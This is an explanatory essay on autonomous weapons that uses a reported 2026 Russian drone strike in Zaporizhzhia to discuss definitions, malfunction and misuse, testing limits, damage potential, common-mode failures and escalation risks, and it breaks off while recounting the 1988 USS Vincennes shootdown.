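# Autonomous weapons: the risks of malfunction and misuse, and whether programmers should plan for them now

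## What an autonomous weapon is, and what it means for one to fail or be misused

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar transmitters by itself, dates from the early 1990s. Governments have spent twelve years discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In August 2026 The New York Times reported that a Russian drone of this kind had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The attack is a good test of the field's definitions because nearly all of them are awkward to apply to it.

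### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The operators set the destination but could not control the drones after that, because the drones had no radio link back to them. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that as one drone came in, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* recounts that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded against the wall of an apartment block where people were sheltering. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman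 Karpiy, 48. The first Ukrainian reports had given two dead and nine injured, Outlook India notes.

The claim that no person picked the final target is an inference from wreckage. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and other Molniya drones that had struck the city. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the American newspaper's investigation, the drones had video cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and none of them was transmitting. They carried a small consumer computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Its contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the pictures of terrain that the drone used to keep to its course and the code that specified which kinds of object to recognise and attack.

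A missing antenna proves little by itself. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out that such a drone might be flying a route programmed before launch. The terrain pictures also fit that explanation. The target types in the code are much harder to explain this way, because a drone that flies to a fixed point doesn't need a description of a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

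The evidence has gaps. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Ukrainians did the forensic work, and Russia has not confirmed any of it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she did so on the condition that the findings hold up. The evidence that Russia flies drones built to choose their own targets looks strong. This drone probably chose its own target in its last seconds, but an outsider has to rely partly on the word of Ukrainian officials and partly on the drone's likeness to the others.

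### Who chooses the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Sensors detect features like heat, shape or speed, and software compares them with a target profile, a stored description of the sort of thing to attack. A close enough match triggers the attack, so "selecting" a target doesn't require the machine to understand what it is attacking. The Red Cross points out that the user therefore does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

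American policy uses almost the same words. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, applies the term to a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a specific target group, but a class of ship does not. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but most of the debate still uses the 2023 wording. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so an old radar-hunting drone can qualify. Using the latest AI only to navigate does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

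Most coverage assumes that the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon, but accounts differ on a detail that matters. Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, while The Insider and Meduza report that they sent it to a specific petrol station. If the station was the target, a person chose it, and the software chose only which part to hit. The propane tanks at one known station could also count as a discrete group, much like the flotilla, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. The case for calling it autonomous seems stronger, because the operators apparently relied on a category, "propane tank", and left the software to find a match, and the directive explicitly rules out general classes. But this depends on how tightly the software confined its search to the station.

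The same problem would arise with purely military targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person chose to attack the formation, but if the drones now search for the tanks one by one, it is no longer clear that a person selected what the drones hit.

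### In, on or out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can step in while the weapon operates. Just Security matches "in" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon still classes a supervised weapon as autonomous because the supervisor can interrupt an attack but does not have to start it.

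These are working terms that states have not agreed on as legal categories, and a weapon's hardware does not reliably show which one applies. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission by itself under supervision, with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack once the drone had found a potential target, which puts the operator back in the loop. An army could change that with an order or a software setting. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a clearer case. The human was out of the loop from launch onwards because the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it off.

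Most of the "AI drones" in the war in Ukraine instead use last-mile autonomy, in which a person picks the target and software steers the weapon for the final part of the attack. The operator might mark a vehicle on the video feed, and the software then stays locked on it even if jamming cuts the radio link. This counts as human in the loop because a person chose the vehicle, but the term slightly overstates human control in the last few seconds, when the link may be gone and nobody can abort if a civilian walks into view.

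Armies want last-mile autonomy because of jamming, which may also lead them to go further. Jamming along the front is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone with no radio link cannot be jammed this way, and it does not give away its operator's position. Last-mile autonomy still needs a link until the operator has marked the target, but armies can remove that need by letting software mark it. The airframe, camera and computer can stay the same, but with the new program a person no longer makes the final decision.

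### Malfunction, accident and misuse

A malfunction, in the broad sense, is any behaviour of the weapon that its operators did not intend, whatever the cause. Directive 3000.09 calls this a "failure" and uses "malfunction" for only one of many causes. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. The definition is deliberately broad, which is sensible because a drone that attacks a bus after an enemy fools its camera has failed as much as one with a faulty circuit. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that a failing system may keep working in a very altered way, which is more alarming in a weapon than if it simply stopped.

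An accident is a malfunction that causes unintended harm to people. Many malfunctions are not accidents because they hurt nobody, as when a drone loses its way and comes down in an empty field. Most weapons are meant to hurt people, so UNIDIR's definition counts harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, and also harm at a time or place that nobody intended.

Misuse, which requires no malfunction, occurs when the weapon does what its user wants and what the user wants is unlawful or wrong.

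The operators in Zaporizhzhia were aiming at a petrol station in a city. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. A fuel depot that supplies an army can be a lawful target. No account of the attack suggests that this station was such a target, and local officials told reporters that Russia's autonomous drones had targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. If the operators wanted to burn a civilian petrol station, the attack was misuse from launch, wherever the drone came down.

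The drone also missed and hit a wall, which its operators presumably did not intend, so it malfunctioned. Whether there was also an accident depends on what they meant to happen to the people nearby. If they were thinking only of the fuel and not of bystanders, the three deaths were an accident as well as a result of misuse. If they wanted to kill civilians, the deaths were not an accident under the plain definition, though they would still count as one under UNIDIR's clause about an unintended place. On the evidence so far, the strike was probably both misuse and an accident, though the accident is less certain.

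Classifying the case this way is useful because the remedies for accidents and for misuse differ and may even conflict. If better engineers had built the drone, it would have flown round the building and hit a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, which might well have killed more people.

The attack is also weaker evidence about machine judgement than the headlines imply, because it is not a clear example of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. On the published accounts, the software seems to have selected the kind of object its developers intended and then flown badly, rather than mistaking an apartment block for a propane tank. A drone on a fixed route that could not select targets could have hit the same wall. Autonomy did contribute in a limited sense, since a pilot with a working video link might have steered clear or broken off the attack.

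### What is in use in late 2026

Last-mile autonomy is now common. Russia and Ukraine have flown drones with machine vision for about two years and use them routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology. The equipment is cheap. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a module from $150 that adds target lock to another maker's drone, and says it raises hit rates two to five times.

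Full autonomy is much rarer, and the record is patchy. New Scientist revealed the earliest Ukrainian case on 10 June 2026. A drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that in 2024 his company's aircraft had gone to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters were sent towards the line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. A later item, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut, and still treats it as unconfirmed. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Without a video link, nobody could see what the drones attacked through their cameras. His company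 has not repeated the trial. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine's armed forces have since run their own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea, using systems that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from those tests.

Ukrainian officials date Russia's Zaporizhzhia tests to May 2026. Russia had deployed a different drone, the V2U, in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later described it as autonomous. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* records that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025. The same timeline lists the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, as a drone that detects and strikes targets on its own.

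The reports disagree on whether any of this amounts to routine use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper that Bondar co-wrote, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. Some pages later, it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. The two statements can be reconciled because "end-to-end" in that paper means a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route, its navigation without GPS, the target and how to attack. The Red Cross and the Pentagon ask only whether the weapon selects and engages targets. Some Russian drones appear to meet that narrower definition, but Meduza describes both armies as still experimenting and machine vision as in use at scale only for the final stage of an attack. As of late 2026, autonomous weapons can fairly be described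 as used in combat, but not yet routinely. Just Security reads Directive 3000.09 as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

There is similar confusion about whether a moral line has already been crossed. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* that this had already happened in the Ukrainian test. That test is the right case to cite because the quadcopters, if the story is true, attacked people simply because they were present. The Zaporizhzhia drone also killed people, but its software was apparently looking for propane tanks.

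### The argument in five steps

Much of the worry about these weapons fits into a single line of argument, which ends with a demand on the people who write the software:

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong target.
2. Some people will misuse them.
3. The danger resembles that of early nuclear weapons.
4. Careful developers can reduce the danger.
5. So programmers should plan for it now.

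A reader can accept or reject each of these claims separately. The claims about wrong targets and misuse are predictions, and it would be surprising if either were false, since every other kind of weapon has hit the wrong targets and fallen into the wrong hands. People disagree more about how often this will happen, how much harm it will do, and how that compares with the record of soldiers and pilots, who also kill the wrong people. Someone who expects software to do so less often can grant that autonomous weapons will make terrible mistakes and still want armies to have more of them. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, and a sceptic can make it without doubting the facts of Zaporizhzhia.

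The nuclear comparison is the boldest claim on the list, but the conclusion can hold without it. A small drone cannot flatten a city, but people plan for dangers far smaller than nuclear war. A more serious objection is that developers' care may make no difference, because armies will remove the safeguards or because the trouble lies with the user. If so, planning by programmers is wasted effort, however great the danger. The claim that they should plan now also needs its own defence. It assumes that early planning does more good than waiting until engineers have seen how these weapons actually fail, and someone could accept the other four steps and still prefer to wait.

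## How an autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target

Autonomous weapons will probably sometimes attack the wrong target, but it is harder to say how this happens and how many wrong attacks one fault can cause before somebody intervenes. The fullest treatment is still *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Hardly any such weapons existed when Scharre wrote it, so much of the evidence comes from airliners, power stations and stock markets.

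According to Scharre, people keep control of an autonomous machine by predicting where it will fail and not using it there, and by correcting it when it fails anyway. Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, they can no longer correct it, so they have to rely on prediction.

### The causes

The most ordinary cause is a coding error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's software down to zero errors, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers to check them. The error rates come from a 2004 handbook and may well be lower now. Most bugs never make a weapon fire at anything, and better tools could remove many of them.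 A harder problem is that software can do exactly what its programmers wrote and still attack the wrong target.

Many newer weapons recognise targets with a neural network, a program that engineers train on many example pictures instead of writing its rules by hand. The network can become much less accurate when a scene doesn't resemble those examples. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a subtler case, in which developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment improves the weapon's scores in Europe but may make it worse in the tropics without the developers noticing.

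Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) both use probabilities to divide it into kinds. Here x is the picture and y is the correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of pictures, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given picture, p(y|x), does not. For example, sand and glare may replace leaves, but a tank should still be labeled a tank. In a label shift, the mix of objects, p(y), changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same picture now deserves a different label. A pickup truck on a certain road may indicate fighters one month and refugees the next.

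Label shift, a change in how common each kind of object is, can raise the share of attacks that hit the wrong target even when the software and its error rate per vehicle stay the same. In an invented example, a recogniser correctly flags 99 of every 100 tanks and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 civilian vehicles. On a battlefield where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it picks out 495 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it picks out about 10 tanks and about 10 civilian vehicles, so half of its attacks are on civilian vehicles.

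People are bad at guessing where a network will fail. Scharre describes an experiment with networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people do, but identified images resembling static or wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6% confidence. UNIDIR repeats a story, possibly apocryphal by its own account, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

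Some failures occur when two things that work properly on their own are combined. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everybody involved knew about the date line, but no test had checked how the software handled it. A US Navy trial in 2025 produced a clearer case. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, which quotes a longer account, a drone boat was under tow when its autonomy mode somehow switched on. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every other object. Roped to the towboat, the drone could not obey the rule, and it raced about until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

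A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn confirms the capsizing and describes a second test, weeks later, in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Neither incident was an attack, but the first shows that even a rule as harmless as keeping clear of other objects can capsize a boat.

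In war, an enemy can cause such failures on purpose. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls this adversarial shift, because an opponent chooses the inputs that will cause errors. Scharre distinguishes hacking, which breaks into the system, from spoofing, which feeds it false data, and from "behavioural hacking", which exploits a reaction the enemy has learned to expect. Behavioural hacking requires no access to the software. An army that knows which radar signal a weapon homes in on can place a decoy where a strike would hurt the side that launched the weapon.

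Defences against the enemy can make a weapon harder for its own side to control. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one, so armies have a reason to want some unpredictability. But this also makes the weapon harder for its own operators to predict, and prediction may be the only control they have left. Cutting the radio link closes one route for hackers, but Scharre points out that malware can still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody can then recall the weapon.

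A weapon can also attack the wrong target while correctly following its operators' target description, if circumstances have changed since they gave it. In UNIDIR's example, a weapon is allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle in an area, and then an ambulance or a bus full of civilians drives in. In Leys's invented scenario, American submersibles have orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. The war destroys their communications, the two sides agree to a ceasefire, and a submersible that cannot receive the news sinks a cruiser during the negotiations. Better target recognition would not have prevented the attack, because the cruiser was a Chinese warship.

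A person who keeps watching after launch can sometimes prevent this kind of mistake. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were guiding a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

### Why testing cannot cover every case

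Engineers can test a weapon in any situation they think of, but they can't test every combination of conditions. Suppose that thirty conditions matter, such as rain, smoke, jamming or a bus in view, and that each is either present or absent. They combine in 2^30 ways, just over a billion, and field tests at one a minute would take about 2,000 years. A fast simulator could run a billion cases, but with sixty conditions there would be about a billion times as many. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all. A simulator also contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so it would miss one that nobody had thought of, such as the date line.

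Nobody tests weapons, bridges or medicines exhaustively. A good sample is usually enough, but for weapons it has to be very large. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks friendly forces in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. Scharre warns that even this rate may not be safe. A large campaign can involve millions of encounters between a weapon and its own side, and each million would produce about a hundred attacks on friendly forces.

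Test conditions must also resemble those of the war, which the enemy helps determine. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, says that certification was developed for systems that always respond to an input in the same way, and that hostile conditions undermine a safety case based on testing alone. Developers of self-driving cars can test them on the roads where they will be used. By 2016 Google's project had covered more than two million kilometres of such roads, and its developers still wanted considerably more. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent test for a weapon.

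Inspecting the software helps less than it used to. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that traditional safety assessment works from design documents and code, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from data. Engineers can prove that code meets a specification, but nobody has a specification that defines "tank" in terms of pixels. Arshadizadeh and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs, comparing incoming data with the training data and lowering the system's confidence as the two diverge. They demonstrated the method on traffic signs in a simulated convoy of vehicles. A weapon with such a monitor could hold fire in a landscape unlike any in its training data. The monitor would probably do little against concept shift, where the picture looks familiar but its meaning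 has changed.

All of this assumes that the weapon in the field is the one the engineers tested. Most AI systems are static, meaning they stop learning before release, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself from what it encounters in use. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification loses much of its meaning for such a system. A test result describes the weapon with one set of learned numbers, and an update changes those numbers, so the old result is evidence about the earlier version. An enemy can also use camouflage and deception to distort what the weapon learns as well as what it sees.

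So far this is a warning about weapons that armies might build. Areej says that the 2026 incidents in Ukraine did not involve adaptation to battlefield data, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats learning after deployment as an optional feature of autonomous weapons rather than part of what makes them autonomous. An army that worries about such learning can freeze the software, but a frozen weapon becomes less effective as the enemy changes tactics, so armies will be tempted to let it learn.

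### How much damage one fault can do

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. It depends on how hazardous the warhead is, what kind of target the weapon attacks, how long it takes someone to correct the failure, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. An army must then count all the identical weapons in use, because a flaw in one is probably in the others too.

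Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one makes the relations easier to see. Let m be the number of shots a weapon carries, r the number of attacks it can make in an hour, t the hours until someone stops it, and k the number of objects within its reach that would fool it. The weapon can make no more wrong attacks than the smallest of m, r × t and k. Multiply by the harm per attack, h, and by the number of identical weapons in use, N:

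D = N × h × min(m, r × t, k)

Only the smallest of the three limits matters, so an improvement to one of them may make a large difference or none. For example, halving the time until correction doesn't help if the weapon has already fired its only shot.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars to isolate the effect of autonomy. The two real ones are the American HARM, a fast missile that homes in on a radar's signal, and the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles while it searches and then dives into its target. The other two are imaginary drones that carry several missiles and can return to base.

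| Weapon | Time in the air | What a person decides | Most wrong attacks by one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | Which radar to attack | One |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | Which area to search | One |
| Drone, human in the loop | Hours | Each target | One before the operator can halt it |
| Drone, human out of the loop | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Which area to search | Every missile it carries |

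If all four weapons had the same faulty recogniser, each would mistake some civilian or friendly object for an enemy radar. A HARM would attack such an object only if it lay inside the missile's narrow field of view during a few minutes of flight. The operator aims the HARM at a particular radar, can consider beforehand whether that radar is in a city, and can decline to fire another. A Harpy can also make at most one wrong attack, but it searches a wide area for hours, so it is much more likely to find an object it mistakes for a radar. Operators can stop launching Harpys once they notice the fault, though they may not be able to recall the ones already in the air.

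The drone with a human in the loop searches as widely as the Harpy, then sends its operator the target data, perhaps with a picture, and waits for approval. If the operator wrongly approves, one missile hits the wrong target and the operator can stop the rest, whereas the drone with no human in the loop keeps firing until it runs out of missiles.

Suppose an army uses 20 HARMs, 20 Harpys and 20 drones that carry six missiles each (the numbers are invented). An operator who fires the HARMs one at a time can stop after the first one hits the wrong target. The 20 Harpys, once in the air, could make 20 wrong attacks, and the 20 drones could make 120 if nobody supervises them. If a human has to approve each attack, the drones might do almost no harm, but this depends on the operators really looking at the pictures. If automation bias leads them to approve whatever target the machine selects, as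 one American Patriot air-defence crew did in Iraq in 2003, they do little except delay the attacks.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons inherently have a higher damage potential. This is true only in comparison with an equivalent weapon that has a human in the loop, and a sceptic can fairly object that the weapons armies use are more like the Harpy than the unsupervised drone. No one could control the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but it had one warhead and could attack only once. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are worried about newer weapons, accept that the Harpy behaves predictably. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a class of AI weapons that make the final selection only within highly specific parameters that people have already set. Scharre also grants that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited settings.

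Limits on time and area help in the same way. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test drone that chose its own target and bombed it, but within an area that people had drawn on a map. In the formula, a small area reduces k and a short flight reduces t.

These replies succeed against the worry about a single machine running amok, but they are weaker against fleets. Armies buy cheap single-use drones by the thousand, so a small m tends to come with a large N. A map also works only while the drone can determine its position. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays a Reuters report that Ukrainian soldiers found Anduril's Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, struggling against Russian jamming of satellite navigation. And a boundary protects only the people outside it, so residents remain at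 risk if the area inside is part of a city.

### When every copy fails together

In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes many weapons, or several safeguards, fail together. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had backup generators in case it lost grid power, and walls about 9 metres high to keep out floods. One earthquake cut the grid power and sent waves more than 12 metres high over the walls, flooding 12 of the 13 backup generators. Each safeguard was sensible by itself, but the designers had in effect assumed that a power cut and a flood would not happen together.

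When weapons run copies of the same software, the average number of errors can be a misleading measure of the danger. Suppose a thousand human operators each make one decision a day, and each has an independent 0.001 probability of attacking the wrong target. A thousand identical weapons also make one decision each a day, but because they share a flaw, there is a 0.001 probability each day that all of them attack the wrong target, and otherwise none does. Both groups average one wrong attack a day.

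| On a given day | Independent operators | Identical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a thousand | 1 in 10^3000 | 1 in 1,000 |

On almost every day, the weapons do better than the human operators. Over a hundred days of trials, the operators would make about a hundred mistakes, while the weapons would have a 90% chance of making none. An army that saw no mistakes from the weapons would reasonably prefer them, but it would have learned nothing about the day when all thousand go wrong. That day could be more than a thousand times as bad as a single mistake, because commanders can apologise for one strike on an ally, but a thousand at once might lose a battle or start a war.

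Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns. Scharre argues that people are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them will hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way. This seems right for misreading a blurred image, but less so for following a bad map or a false intelligence report, which can mislead a whole army. Identical weapons also don't all operate in the same conditions. A flaw that only fog triggers won't affect the weapons that are flying in sunshine. The danger is greatest when something triggers the flaw in all of them at once, as a software update or an enemy's signal might.

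The US Navy saw a mild version of this problem in May 2025, while launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen, according to The Daily Upside, began to reject their inputs and idle. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats ashore the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal's report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration. Anduril responded to the wider coverage by saying "we do fail … a lot", and a company that finds faults in exercises is arguably doing what it should. Stopping was also the safer way to fail. But the boats failed together, as one would expect when they share software, and another fault in that software might not make them stop.

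### Normal accidents

Each failure described so far had a cause that someone could have found. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems finding individual faults doesn't help much, because accidents come from combinations of small faults that nobody could list in advance. He called these normal accidents and argued that they happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways the operators do not foresee or see. It is tightly coupled if there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one passes to the next before anyone can step in.

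The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked their water. A repair tag for something else covered the control panel light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. The core was still hot, and pressure rose in the water around it. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. Its indicator light failed, and a third of the water escaped.

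The accident reached this stage in thirteen seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, and the clean-up cost $1 billion.

The relief valve was itself a safety device. From cases like this, UNIDIR concludes that every added safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and that it may tempt operators to take more risks. Scharre still recommends one safeguard, having a person approve each attack, because the pause for approval keeps one wrong engagement from leading straight to the next.

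The theory applies better to some autonomous weapons than to others. A fleet of armed drones that share data, divide up targets and react to an enemy's fleet fits Perrow's description well. A single drone with a camera and one warhead has less in common with a nuclear plant, even if its neural network is opaque. It might fail for any of the reasons above, but the term "normal accident" would fit such a failure poorly.

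Scharre claims that accidents in such systems are inevitable over a long enough period, but this doesn't show how often they will happen. The same is true of anything whose chance of failing never falls to zero, whether it fails once a week or once in ten thousand years. A long safe record can't refute the claim, because an accident could still happen later. Advocates of what researchers call high-reliability organisations dispute that accidents are inevitable at all, and point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The theory gives armies a reason to plan for failures they can't foresee, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

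Scharre acknowledges that nobody can estimate the rates well. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than a hundred missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. Armies know much less about their autonomous weapons than NASA knew about the shuttle, so any confident figure from either side of the debate is suspect.

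### Escalation at machine speed

The worst interactions may be between weapons on opposite sides, since neither army can test its software against the other's. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% within minutes. According to the US financial regulator, it began when an automated program took about 20 minutes to complete a very large sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Later research has disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, which would make the crash partly a case of behavioural hacking. Most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

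Leys applies the pattern to weapons. In one of his scenarios, an American combat drone over the South China Sea classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. Neither government ordered a strike. The clash destroys both machines and their records, so nobody can find out why either machine acted as it did, and each side accuses the other. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar case on a land border, where an armed patrol robot mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's machines fire back, there could be several exchanges of fire before an officer understands the first.

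Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre argues that they exist because a regulator oversees the traders, and that war has no such regulator. Each army would have to build safeguards into its own weapons, and might hesitate to do so if the enemy's weapons had none.

The analogy also has limits that support the sceptic. A trading program can place thousands of orders in the time a drone takes to turn round, and unlike a drone, it can't run out of ammunition. Weapons have to travel to their targets, which sometimes gives people minutes to react, though missiles at close range may leave them only seconds. The clashes at sea and on the border are both hypothetical.

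Leys thinks that machines could sometimes calm a crisis. A government can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot, because no family is grieving and the public is less likely to demand revenge. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January 2016 caused an outcry, but the public hardly reacted when China seized an American underwater drone that December. A claim of malfunction, true or not, might also give both sides an excuse to back down. Leys concludes that using autonomous weapons to patrol disputed territory may make crises more frequent but less dangerous. He adds that leaders may send machines where they would not have risked a crew, creating encounters that would not otherwise have happened. Even a small chance that one of these encounters becomes a war could add greatly to the expected number of deaths.

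## What past accidents with automated weapons show

Armies and navies have used weapons that can find and fire at targets largely by themselves since at least the 1980s. Most are air defences, because an incoming missile leaves people very little time to react. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, at least 30 countries have such defences. Some of these weapons have killed civilians or soldiers on their own side, and official inquiries have reconstructed several of the accidents in detail. In most of these cases, a person approved the mistaken attack. In the deadliest, the crew made the error even though the machine had the correct data.

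### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used. The airliner, Iran Air flight 655 to Dubai, was heading towards the ship. About seven minutes after it took off, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

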